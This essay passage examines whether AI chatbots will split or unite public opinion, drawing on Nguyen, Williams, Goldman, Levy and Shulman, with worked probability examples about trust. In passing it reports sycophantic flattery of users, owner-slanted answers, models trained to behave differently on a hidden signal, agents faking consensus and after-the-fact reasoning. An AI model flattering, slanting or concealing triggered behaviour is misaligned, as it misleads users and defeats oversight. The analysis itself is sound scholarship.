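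Nguyen thinks that bubbles are fairly fragile, because people who have merely missed some evidence still share a standard with the people outside and can respond to the evidence when someone shows it to them. In an echo chamber, seeing such evidence may do nothing or even backfire. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about child trafficking at a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of his online forum decided that he was a paid actor and took his report as more evidence of the conspiracy. Nguyen is therefore not reassured by studies showing that many people visit news sites from across the political spectrum. These studies are evidence against bubbles, but they don't show whether people believe what they read on those sites. Similarly, evidence that people use several AIs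 wouldn't show that they trust them all.

Political leaders can encourage this kind of distrust. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A listener who accepts that description has a reason to discount a chatbot's answer before hearing it. Nguyen calls this technique "evidential preemption," a term taken from the philosopher Endre Begby. A leader predicts that outsiders will deny something, and when they do, the denial has no effect and the leader looks well informed.

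People sometimes distrust an AI because of its record, though. A conservative can point to an audit, cited by Timoneda, that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian part of a political questionnaire. Timoneda also cites an audit in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A liberal can point to Grok's answers on climate. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a group whose members discredit outsiders for being outsiders, whatever their record. Someone who distrusts DeepSeek's chatbot about Tiananmen is responding to its record, but that record alone doesn't justify rejecting its answer to a chemistry question.

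### How careful people can come to trust different AIs

People can come to trust an AI to different degrees even when they reason carefully and no leader manipulates them. Suppose Nora and Greg disagree about whether a rise in the minimum wage eliminated many jobs in their state. Nora thinks there is an 80% chance that it eliminated few jobs, and Greg thinks there is a 20% chance. They consult an AI that neither has used before. Both think it is equally likely that the AI is right 90% of the time on such questions or only 50% of the time. The AI answers that the rise eliminated few jobs.

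Both should now believe the claim more. If the claim is true, the chance of that answer was 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. If it is false, the chance was 0.3, the average of 0.1 and 0.5. So each person multiplies their odds by 7/3. Nora goes from 80% to about 90%, and Greg from 20% to about 37%. The gap between them narrows from 60 points to about 53.

Nora and Greg should also revise their trust in the AI. Given Nora's view of the claim, a good AI had a 74% chance of giving this answer (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), while a coin had a 50% chance, so she raises her probability that the AI is good from 50% to about 60%. Given Greg's view, a good AI had only a 26% chance of giving it, so he lowers his probability to about 34%. Both have followed the rules of probability exactly, yet they now disagree more about whether to trust the AI, even though they disagree less about the claim.

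Their beliefs separate too as they ask about more claims. Suppose they ask about four more, again starting at 80% and 20% on each, and the AI agrees with Nora every time. If the claims are independent of one another, the figures are as follows.

| | Nora | Greg |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the first claim, at the start | 80% | 20% |
| After one answer | 90% | 37% |
| After five answers | 95% | 22% |
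| Trust in the AI, at the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one answer | 60% | 34% |
| After five answers | 88% | 4% |

Greg has taken back nearly all of his first concession because he now has little trust in the source that persuaded him. On a sixth claim, the same answer would move Nora from 80% to 96% and Greg only from 20% to 21%. If the AI had sided with each of them equally often, their trust would have stayed equal. An AI can therefore divide people in this way by agreeing with one side much more often than the other, and even an accurate AI would do that if that side were right more often.

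This happens faster when a person already suspects that the AI is slanted. Suppose Greg had started with a 10% suspicion that the AI's owner had set it to take Nora's side whatever the facts, and had split the other 90% equally between the first two possibilities. After five answers, his suspicion would be about 87%. Nora should be uneasy too, because an AI set to agree with her would have given the same answers. If she had also started at 10%, her suspicion would have risen to about 47%. A person who picks an AI because it agrees with them has even more reason to discount its agreement. Nguyen makes the same point about a dieter who chooses advisers who already favour the diet.

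Checking the AI on claims they can both verify would bring Nora's and Greg's views of it closer together. In the version without the suspicion, if they looked up twenty other claims and found that the AI had got eighteen right, Greg's trust would rise from 4% to about 98%. This assumes he treats its accuracy on those claims as a guide to its accuracy on the minimum wage, which he might not. A system can be excellent on chemistry and slanted on one political subject, as DeepSeek's chatbot was on Tiananmen, so Greg could reasonably ask for checks on the disputed subject. They would then need to agree on how to check claims about the minimum wage.

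### Fixed facts and adaptable style

One reply to this view is that an AI could adapt to people without telling them different things about the world. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) calls this bounded personalisation. A system could freely vary its tone, length, format and technical level. On value-laden subjects it could adapt only with safeguards, such as telling users what it has inferred about them and letting them correct it. Its factual accuracy would not depend on users' preferences. One user might get equations and another a plain summary, but both would get the same numbers.

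Developers can already do much of this. In Timoneda's experiment, every system followed the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but most of them kept their position on climate change under repeated pressure. The boundary is still hard to draw, because Gârbacea counts emphasis among the things that may vary. In the trial of the heart drug, one summary could emphasize the 80 fewer deaths and another the 320 patients who died despite taking it. Both would be accurate, but they could give two readers opposite impressions of the drug.

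The proposal also assumes that providers have enough reason to tell users things they don't want to hear. The evidence on demand for flattery is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings of AI answers, of the kind that developers use in training. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often when the user was right. On mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, however, users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. Choosing between two replies is also different from deciding which service to pay for. A provider that quietly flattered its users might not be penalised for it either, since users can't see from their own conversations what the AI tells other people. Timoneda proposes running the same scripts with different scripted users at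 every new release and publishing the results.

A provider could give every user the same facts and still choose those facts in a partisan way. Bounded personalisation would stop an AI from giving climate sceptics a weaker answer than other users get, but its owner could still make it give everyone the weaker answer. An owner may do this for political reasons or because rules like China's require it. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits on personalisation through open deliberation, with ways for people to contest the result. That could work for people who merely use different AIs, but people who already believe the other side controls the AI companies would first have to be persuaded that it doesn't also control the deliberation.

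## The view that AI will draw people together

The philosopher Dan Williams expects AI to have roughly the opposite effect from social media, where everyone gets a different feed. People who fear that each side will have its own AI often have social media in mind, but in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay from March 2026, he argues that social media moved influence from experts to the crowd and that large language models are moving it back. If he is right, people who now rely on rival sources will increasingly hear the same thing.

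### Experts on demand

For most of the twentieth century, editors, producers and academics decided which views reached a large audience. Social media let anyone bypass them. Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, argues that it mostly revealed and normalised beliefs people already held, whereas many critics blame it for manipulating the public. In his 2026 essay, which Roper (2026) quotes at length in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Williams describes populism as the growing influence of ideas that elites had marginalised, including conspiracy theories and quack science. He also thinks social media lowered the quality of political talk. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he blames likes and reposts, which quickly show commentators what their followers want, and algorithms that amplify alarming and divisive messages.

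Language models mostly give people expert opinion, which someone who suspects that vaccines cause autism could always have looked up. The blogger Noah Smith, in an article that Asia Times republished, quotes Williams's explanation of why hearing it from an AI would make a difference. An AI can address the person's particular doubt, go through the evidence, and keep answering questions without getting tired or frustrated. It is also polite. Human experts can be partisan or annoying, and people may hear condescension when an expert corrects them. Williams thinks AI delivers the same opinion without threatening anyone's status.

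In *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), the economist Lionel Page argues that AI will reduce experts' market power, which sounds like the opposite prediction. His example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and often treated his credentials as an answer to critics. Both predictions could come true. If patients can easily find out what most researchers in a field think, the consensus gains influence and an individual expert who departs from it loses some, whether or not that expert is right.

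### Why different AIs might agree

Williams builds on the work of the journalist Dylan Matthews, who in *Pro-social media* calls a communication technology "diverging" if its spread drives people's senses of reality apart and "converging" if it brings them closer. The printing press was diverging because it spread Protestant ideas and let scholars compare texts that no twelfth-century monk could have read side by side, which made the contradictions between them easier to see. American network television was converging. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts, all of which relied heavily on official sources.

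Matthews thinks language models are converging too, and his main example comes from X. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people argued over whether a video showed her trying to run him over. Some of them asked Grok. Its answers were that she hadn't tried to, and that the agent wasn't justified in using lethal force. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave similar answers. His explanation is that developers train all of these models in much the same way on very similar collections of text. A chatbot also behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it some context, whereas a social media feed is personal from the start. (Assistants that store notes on their users now supply some of that context automatically.)

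Grok's answers displeased many of the conservatives in the thread. If the answers changed their minds about the video, Grok was working as a shared standard. If they just trusted Grok less afterward, the AIs agreed with one another but the people were no closer to settling their disagreement.

Smith expects AI to pull people towards the middle for a slightly different reason. A Democrat on social media mostly hears from other Democrats, but an AI's training text comes from both parties, so its answers should be closer to the country's average opinion. Williams instead expects AI to pull people towards expert opinion, which is often far from the average. When it is, a model can't give both. Which one it gives will affect who trusts it, since populists have much less reason to object to average opinion.

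Convergence may also depend more on the market than on the technology. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), groups radio with television as media whose high barriers to entry gave elites and experts a monopoly. But Smith cites Charles Coughlin, who used American radio in the 1930s to call for an end to democracy, as an earlier divisive broadcaster. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) also objects that radio was always more democratic than television, even though large companies and state broadcasters quickly took over most of the spectrum. Smith thinks monopoly later made the media calmer, as newspapers came to dominate their cities and scarce frequencies protected broadcasters from competition. AI could move in the opposite direction. A few companies now train the leading models, but if any faction could cheaply retrain a good model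 to its own taste, the similarity that Matthews observed might not last.

### What AI companies sell

Williams gives a commercial reason to expect the shared answers to be accurate. Social media platforms earn money from attention, and outrage holds attention. AI companies instead hope to make huge profits by putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" (Williams, quoted by Roper), and partisan or false answers would make their product worse. They could also damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits.

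This reasoning is strongest where customers notice mistakes. A programmer whose code keeps crashing will try another AI, but a voter with a false belief about tariffs loses almost nothing by it, because one vote hardly ever decides an election, and the belief may be pleasant to hold. AIs may therefore become accurate about politics only as a by-product of becoming accurate about other subjects. That could happen if companies find it hard to train a model that reasons well about code and badly about immigration.

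Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, thinks people would buy such a lopsided product if its maker gave them an excuse. Few people want a service that openly promises to lie to them, and even the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* took its name from the Russian word for truth. But someone certain of their religion might ask an AI to help them keep their faith, and the AI could then explain away every conflict between that faith and how it reasons about practical matters such as plumbing.

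Roper has doubts about the companies that control AI as well as their customers. He thinks these companies have even less interest than media owners in challenging the powerful. He also points out that Google has begun testing a feature that changes the headlines of other publishers' stories. A reader who follows an AI's answer to its source may find that the same company has edited how the source appears.

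### Advisers that rival parties could check

Shulman describes a way for rivals to agree without having to trust a company. Suppose a legislator asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, and the answer suits OpenAI. The advice might be sound, but the legislator has good reason to doubt it. Shulman imagines a future in which opposing parties can check for themselves:

1. Computer scientists on the left and on the right each train a model to predict events accurately, or start from an existing model.
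2. Each team examines the inside of its model with interpretability techniques, looking for what the model represents as true, as distinct from what some group would like to hear.
3. Each team uses this to get answers to disputed questions.
4. The teams compare their answers.

Shulman expects the answers to match. He points out that religions have incompatible creation stories, yet scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived. Matching answers would give the parties a Schelling point, an outcome people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. A voter who understood none of the technical work could still see that people with opposite interests had got the same result. Shulman thinks that even 5% of voters could have an enormous effect as swing voters if they took such advice seriously. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) describes a more ordinary use,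 in which citizens have AI agents compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with their earlier statements.

If the parties accepted this procedure before they knew who it would favour, they would fully share a standard. But the procedure works only if the models don't share mistakes. Matthews's explanation for why today's models agree is a reason for caution, because models that learned the same error from the same text would agree on that error too. Training on predictions should help, since the result of a drug trial doesn't depend on what people wrote about the drug beforehand. It would help less with claims that no result can test.

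Checking a rival's model was also very hard when Shulman spoke, and he wanted governments to fund research on it. Someone can train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular signal, and then behave differently. A company or country with a lead in AI may refuse to hand over its model for inspection, and most voters couldn't evaluate it anyway. So Shulman wanted each faction to have people it trusts involved in building and auditing the models. He thought Musk's standing among Republicans might make Grok useful for this, especially if conservatives got unexpected but true answers from it and progressives got them from ChatGPT. His best guess was that people would largely converge on the truth about empirical questions. He worried more about countries such as North Korea, whose governments already manage what people believe and could use AI to do it better.

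### An attempt to measure the pull

Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative", and Hvylya reports that Williams's strongest reason for believing it is his experience of using the models. In March 2026, Burn-Murdoch tried to test the idea with data. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey that includes questions about policy, and had chatbots discuss each one several times with users simulated by language models. Half of these users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched users to chatbots using YouGov polling on which AI each party's supporters prefer, so the design allowed for people choosing an AI they find congenial.

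According to Hvylya, Grok's answers moved users towards the centre-right, while those of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them about as strongly towards the centre-left. Most of Grok's users therefore moved right, but the hardline conservatives among them moved towards the centre. Most users of the other three moved left, but those on the far left moved towards the centre.

James Rosen-Birch, a technologist writing in UnHerd (2026), criticized how Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion. Burn-Murdoch took a weighted average of the user's starting opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%), and cited a study in *Science* to justify this. Rosen-Birch replies that the study tested models instructed to persuade people, and doesn't support a 20% shift for everyone in ordinary conversation.

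To see how much the formula contributes, suppose 0 is the most liberal position on a topic and 10 is the most conservative, and that GPT's answer is 4 and Grok's is 6.

| User | Chatbot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardline liberal | GPT | 1 | 1.6 |
| Moderate | GPT | 5 | 4.8 |
| Moderate | Grok | 5 | 5.2 |
| Hardline conservative | Grok | 9 | 8.4 |

The gap between the hardliners shrinks from 8 points to 6.8. With a weight of 5% instead of 20%, it would shrink only to 7.7, so the size of the effect reflects Burn-Murdoch's assumption rather than a finding. Any weight above zero gives the same direction, which depends only on where the chatbots' answers fall. The two moderates start in the same place and end up 0.4 points apart. Chatbots with different leanings can therefore draw extremists together while pushing moderates apart, and Burn-Murdoch's own results fit this pattern.

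Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. This seems wrong, since Hvylya quotes Burn-Murdoch as finding that hardliners on both sides still moved away from extreme beliefs when the chatbots knew their politics. Chatbots that simply agreed with them would not have had that effect. But Burn-Murdoch's test doesn't cover months of conversation with an assistant that remembers its user, which is closer to the cases of delusion that worry Matthews.

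Even after this criticism, the analysis still shows that chatbots' answers on these topics tended to be less extreme than the views of committed partisans. But no people took part, so it contains no evidence about what people come to believe. Real users can ignore an answer or decide that the chatbot is biased. Experiments do show that AI can change political opinions, although LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive arguments in the *Science* study tended to be the least accurate. People also have to ask chatbots about politics before the answers can influence them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale.

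Even a real shift in opinion would be weak evidence of a shared standard. A conservative who moves from 9 to 8.4 may have found one argument convincing and still have no intention of accepting Grok's next answer. Someone who now relies on Grok to settle political questions could show the same shift on Burn-Murdoch's measure.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Some critics accept that AI will bring people together but see this as the danger. Williams concedes much to them. Hvylya quotes him as writing that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that AI might reduce the diversity of views in society. He compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, which would have gathered facts by scientific methods and explained them to the public. Lippmann put too much faith in the experts who would run them, and Williams thinks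 the same problem remains when AI companies do the explaining.

Network television had this problem. In 1961, CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. Matthews notes that Smith could have said the same things without trouble a few years later, because the national mood had changed. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) credits the television era with broad agreement on basic facts, but adds that this consensus also helped the government wage a war based on lies.

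The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett made this argument about science in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They warned of "monocultures of knowing", by analogy with farms that grow a single crop, which are efficient but can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Questions and methods that suit AI could crowd out the rest. Researchers might then believe that they were exploring every promising hypothesis when they were exploring only those that AI tools can test. This could happen without anyone making an error that a colleague could point out.

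A feedback loop between human and AI writing could make a monoculture worse. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* describes two experiments on simulated social media in which people who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, but ones closer in meaning to the summaries. If developers train later models on writing like this, those models will learn from text that AI has already influenced. Suppose 70% of the text on some medical question supports a mistaken view, and an AI trained on that text gives the majority view as its answer. If a third of the people who write about the question next year adopt the AI's answer, and the rest divide as before, the mistaken share rises to 80%. After two more rounds it is about 91%, although nobody has found new evidence. The same process would drive out a mistaken minority view, so the loop strengthens whichever view starts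 ahead. It weakens if developers select their training text carefully, or if someone runs a new trial and people notice.

A mistake that everyone shares is harder to discover than one that people dispute, because a dispute gives somebody a reason to check. Suppose twenty research groups each have an independent 10% chance per year of noticing an error. The chance that at least one of them notices it within a year is 88%. If all twenty rely on the same AI's reading of the evidence, that chance may be close to 10%. And if people treat the AI's conclusion as final, as Daniel did with the heart drug, even a new trial may not expose the error.

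A shared mistake may be easier to correct, though. Once an AI company accepts that its model is wrong about a drug, it can change the answer for hundreds of millions of users within weeks. No medical association could change its members' habits that quickly. The main dangers are therefore that the mistake takes a long time to discover, and that the company ignores whoever finds it.

### Consensus for most people

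The fears of uniformity and of fragmentation can both come true. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, residents read different newspapers and hold different beliefs about local crime, but all accept the county's crime figures as final. Some years later, 85 of them ask the same AI about everything and take its answer as final, even when it contradicts a county figure. The other 15 distrust the AI and still go by the county. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of residents, 3,570 consist of two AI users, who now rarely disagree about crime, so an opinion poll would show that the town had moved towards consensus. But in 1,275 pairs, about a quarter of the total, one person uses the AI and the other distrusts it, and these two have lost the standard they used to share.

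Williams's own account of social media suggests who the refusers might be. If many people turned to social media because it carried views that elites had kept out, they have the same reason to turn away from a chatbot that delivers elite opinion, however politely. The agreement among AIs may even add to their suspicion. One commenter on the Language Log post said the AIs they had used were "quite distinctly not on the side of climate scepticism" and saw this as censorship, though Williams would call the same answers expert opinion.

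How badly the town divides depends on what the majority gives up. If the 85 still trust the county's figures over the AI when the two conflict, they can settle a dispute with the refusers as they did before. They lose that option if they stop accepting the figures, or if the county stops collecting them because nearly everyone asks the AI.

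## The view that people can judge sources they cannot follow

The fourth view is that people have always depended on reasoning they couldn't follow, and can often judge a source without following its reasoning. When all 100 residents of that town accepted the county's crime figures, hardly any of them had counted a crime, but this shared standard still settled their disputes. People who hold this view expect reliance on AI to work in much the same way.

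### How much people already take on trust

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Her reasons concern the expert, for instance that he has done the necessary research. They do not strengthen the case for the claim itself, so a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence.

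Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then analysed it, measuring 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig leaves the reader to choose between concluding that a person can know something without having the evidence for it and concluding that the group knows it but no single member does.

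In a second paper (1991), Hardwig put more weight on character. Kappel (2014) explains in *Believing on Trust* that Hardwig thought scientists must trust their colleagues to be truthful, competent and conscientious, usually without being able to check. It is unclear whether anyone could trust an AI in this sense. Kappel's own account avoids the problem by treating trust as a disposition to believe what a person or other source asserts. This disposition can produce knowledge if it discriminates between sources and gives way to evidence against them. Daniel's trust in his AI meets these conditions unless he takes its verdict as final.

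Hardwig grants that when experts disagree, a layperson can decide rationally what to believe only if she can rank the experts or has reason to think that one of them is biased or lying. Otherwise she must suspend judgement or choose on some basis that isn't rational. People who use AI could face such disagreements often, because they can get a second opinion in seconds.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

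Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, tries to help a novice choose between two rival experts when she has no opinions in their field that she would rely on. He calls a statement in an expert's argument esoteric if the novice can't assess its truth, and exoteric if she can. Most of the important statements will be esoteric, so she can seldom decide between the experts by listening to their arguments.

But a statement can change from esoteric to exoteric. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on the day itself anyone in the streets of Santa Fe will be able to tell. If the same forecaster keeps being right about such things, a novice can conclude that the forecaster has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Similarly, a person who doesn't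 know what is wrong with an air conditioner can still feel whether it blows cold air after a repair. Success is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
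3. what "meta-experts", meaning people who assess experts, think of them (including their degrees and other credentials)
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman wrote about human experts, but all five can be applied to AIs. Suppose Leila wants to buy a house beside a river. She asks two AIs, Alder and Birch, how likely the house is to flood in the next twenty years. Alder's answer is 5% and Birch's is 40%, and she can't follow the flood modelling behind either figure.

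### Signs that get weaker

Goldman thinks a novice who can't work out which argument is sound can still notice that one expert has a reply to every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. She can take this as a sign that the first is more expert. He considers quick and smooth replies a much poorer sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too.

An AI's ability to answer every objection is little evidence that it is right. A human who doesn't know a subject tends to run out of answers, but Alder and Birch can each keep producing fluent rebuttals even if their estimates are bad. Statistics can also persuade people for poor reasons. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged claims with the help of an AI and some evidence given without its sources. Some of them found the evidence more credible when it contained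 statistics. Argument is still useful to Leila when it turns up an exoteric claim, one she can check herself. If Birch replies that Alder's estimate assumes a flood wall upstream, Leila can go and see whether there is one.

Suppose Leila asks three more AIs and they all side with Alder. Goldman warns against simply counting how many experts agree, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his word. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is less likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong than when the first is right. This can happen if the second expert worked from separate evidence, or examined the first one's reasons critically and was ready to reject them.

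AIs often fail this condition because they rely on the same sources. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) analysed 366,120 forced choices by eight models and found that seven of them ranked government and regulatory sources as the most trustworthy. If the official flood map is out of date, models that defer to it will make the same mistake. How strongly their agreement supports a claim depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which people can measure. The models differed more over kinds of evidence. GPT-5 Nano and Grok favoured systematic reviews and controlled trials, while Claude gave more weight to lived experience and familiar patterns. Two AIs may therefore disagree because they weigh the same evidence differently, and then Leila won't find an error in either one's reasoning that explains the disagreement.

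### Signs that can get stronger

A source's interests are among the easier things for a novice to check. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. If Alder belongs to a website that earns a commission on house sales, Leila has a similar reason to discount its 5% estimate. She can also test an AI for sycophancy by asking once as a hopeful buyer and again, from a fresh account, as someone who wants an excuse to pull out, which would be awkward to do with a human surveyor. If the estimate changes, her wishes are affecting it. This test wouldn't reveal a bias that is the same for every user, and Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect.

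An AI has no degree, but outside auditors can do the job of examiners and test it far more thoroughly than anyone tests a person. An auditor could give Alder and Birch the details of a thousand riverside houses, then repeat the test with different wording. The auditor could run both tests again after every update, because the version that passed in March may not be the one Leila is using in June.

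Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, though novices often can't get them. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often an expert witness has been right. But an AI can answer the same thousand questions for anyone who asks, and if someone stores its river forecasts before the outcomes are known, people who understand nothing about rivers can count how many came true. Goldman notes that once novices have verified a few experts by their track records, they can also reasonably give some trust to the people those experts have trained or recommended.

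Even perfect track records can mislead a group that relies on them too heavily. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round and could see how accurate everyone's past predictions had been. In one version, they used these records only to rank their colleagues, while in the other they also moved their own beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records. Under plausible conditions, the scientists who adjusted their beliefs ended up less accurate on the whole, and being consulted most was a poorer sign of being right. Huang attributes this to the group settling too early on the opinions of a few members. Something similar could happen with AIs. If Alder's developers start training it on Birch's answers because Birch tops the rankings, Alder's later successes will be weaker evidence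 of Alder's own reliability.

### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's five signs are the right ones and that people already use them. But he argues that they cannot help a novice who is truly unsure whom to trust, because using any of them well takes expertise that the novice lacks.

A well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert who isn't good at debating. Agreement among experts counts only if they are independent enough, and people who reject the consensus on climate change often attribute it to groupthink. To answer them, a novice would need to know how much climate scientists ought to rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy (a biologist accepts evolution partly on other people's word), and the right amount varies between fields in ways that only specialists can judge. Meta-experts raise the same problem,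 since the novice must decide which of them to trust. Dissenters can set up their own institutions and prizes, and find allies with excellent credentials. Scientists have interests too, since they depend on grants and want prestige, and it takes inside knowledge to see why industry money might distort research more.

Levy thinks track records are less useful than they seem. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old pads needed replacing. Researchers can also disagree about what happened even after the event. One study estimated that the 2008 recession led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in wealthy countries, while other research suggests that total deaths tend to fall in a recession. Levy does accept that someone who has no idea how ChatGPT works can tell when it breaks down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all.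 That wouldn't help Leila, because a bad flood estimate looks the same as a good one.

Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges questions in someone else's field. Philosophers generally consider trespassers unreliable, and a novice who picks a winner between two experts knows even less than a trespasser does. Levy argues that people actually use Goldman's signs to *extend* trust they already have. Someone who trusts the universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a news channel will trust the guest it introduces as an expert. Viewers of Fox News and readers of the *New York Times* both respond sensibly to the credentials they are given, and neither group does much checking. If one group ends up with worse beliefs, it is because it started out trusting worse sources. Levy advises people to "trust well", but admits that this advice may not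 be very useful.

### Starting with the wrong AI

Suppose that Birch's 40% is about right, and that Leila's brother Tom has relied on Alder for years. Tom wants to be careful, so he goes through Goldman's list. He asks Alder to compare the two arguments, to find out what other experts think, and to look into Birch's audits, owners and past forecasts. Alder's answers all favour Alder. Tom has done everything on the list, but every answer came from the source he was checking. Leila, who has always used Birch, gets the opposite result by the same method. She is right, but she hasn't reasoned any better than Tom.

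People in Tom's position may also be less inclined to look further. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people used an AI to help them check facts. Those who trusted it more were more likely to follow its advice and reported using the underlying evidence less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the evidence, and the study doesn't establish which caused which.

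Levy's objection leaves Tom stuck only if Alder is unreliable about itself as well as about floods. If its flood estimates are poor because its developers trained it on an old map, it may still report accurately that auditors ranked it below Birch, and Tom could learn from that to trust it less about rivers. This wouldn't work if Alder's owner had trained it to defend its reputation, or if it had adjusted its answers to suit Tom's evident loyalty.

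Most people also trust more than one source. Tom may trust his insurer, a friend who is a surveyor, and a neighbour who has lived on the street for forty years. If all three expect the house to flood, extending his trust from them to Birch would correct his mistake, and Levy's account allows for this. Tom is more likely to stay mistaken if he stops asking the surveyor because Alder is quicker. Relying on one AI for everything therefore carries a risk beyond the AI's error rate, since people stop consulting the other sources that might have exposed its errors.

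Tom can also check some things himself. Levy objects that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now." On this view, people have already settled the disputes they could settle by looking, so looking doesn't help with the ones that remain. This is convincing about climate change, which people have argued over for decades, but less so about AIs, because each new model has no track record and will answer questions on almost any subject, including many that nobody disputes. Tom could ask both AIs every Friday whether the river will cover the footpath by Sunday, and then go and look. After twenty weekends he would have some evidence of his own about how reliable Alder and Birch are.

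He would know much less about the next twenty years. Like Greg with the minimum wage, he would have to judge how far a good record on questions such as this weekend's water level carries over to questions about floods in the 2040s. That takes some knowledge of hydrology, so Levy's objection applies in full. Tom and Leila can share a standard for short-range forecasts but have no shared standard for the long-range forecast that matters to the purchase.

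### Making AI trustworthy by design

Levy proposes changing people's surroundings so that the signs they already follow lead them to reliable sources. He compares this with the growth of trade, when trade associations, stock exchanges and government regulation took the place of personal reputation as people began to buy from strangers. He warns that governments or companies with enough power to do the same for information would be tempted to abuse that power.

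Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, make detailed proposals of this kind. The group works at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so it has an interest in the outcome in Goldman's sense. They argue that an AI on which people rely for knowledge should have three properties:

- *Competence*: before wide release, it should reach agreed levels of performance in each field, in tests supervised by experts. It should be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and to explain why a debate exists.
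- *Falsifiability*: on request, it should provide an audit trail showing which sources and tools it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold.
- *Virtuous behaviour*: it should reliably be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its conclusions, whatever is going on inside it.

They also propose institutions and technology to support these properties. Each AI agent could carry a cryptographically protected credential that identifies its owner, its version and the main data behind it. The public would help decide how much error is acceptable in an AI that works on its own in fields such as medicine and law. Libraries and universities could maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of material that people have checked. When two trustworthy agents give conflicting information, a third "verifier" agent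 could examine both agents' records, decide between them and record its own reasoning.

The verifier does little to answer Levy, because it is a meta-expert and Tom would have to decide whether to trust it. The proposal also applies to two agents already known to be trustworthy, but trustworthiness is what Tom and Leila disagree about. Credentials could show Tom who owns Birch, but he would still have to judge whether that owner is honest. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that agents might work together to create a false consensus by producing material that seems to come from many independent sources. They also acknowledge that the mere presence of an explanation can make users too confident, and that the reasoning current models write out may be a justification produced after the fact.

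Agreed levels of competence help more, though they don't make novices better at choosing. If AIs that give bad flood estimates never reach home buyers, fewer people will start out like Tom, and how each person chooses will matter less. This is close to what Levy wants. The approach works only if the people who set the levels get them right and the losing side accepts them. Marchal and colleagues want experts, educators and community representatives to help set them. If people Tom trusts had agreed to a test before anyone knew which AI would pass, he would have a reason independent of Alder to accept the result.

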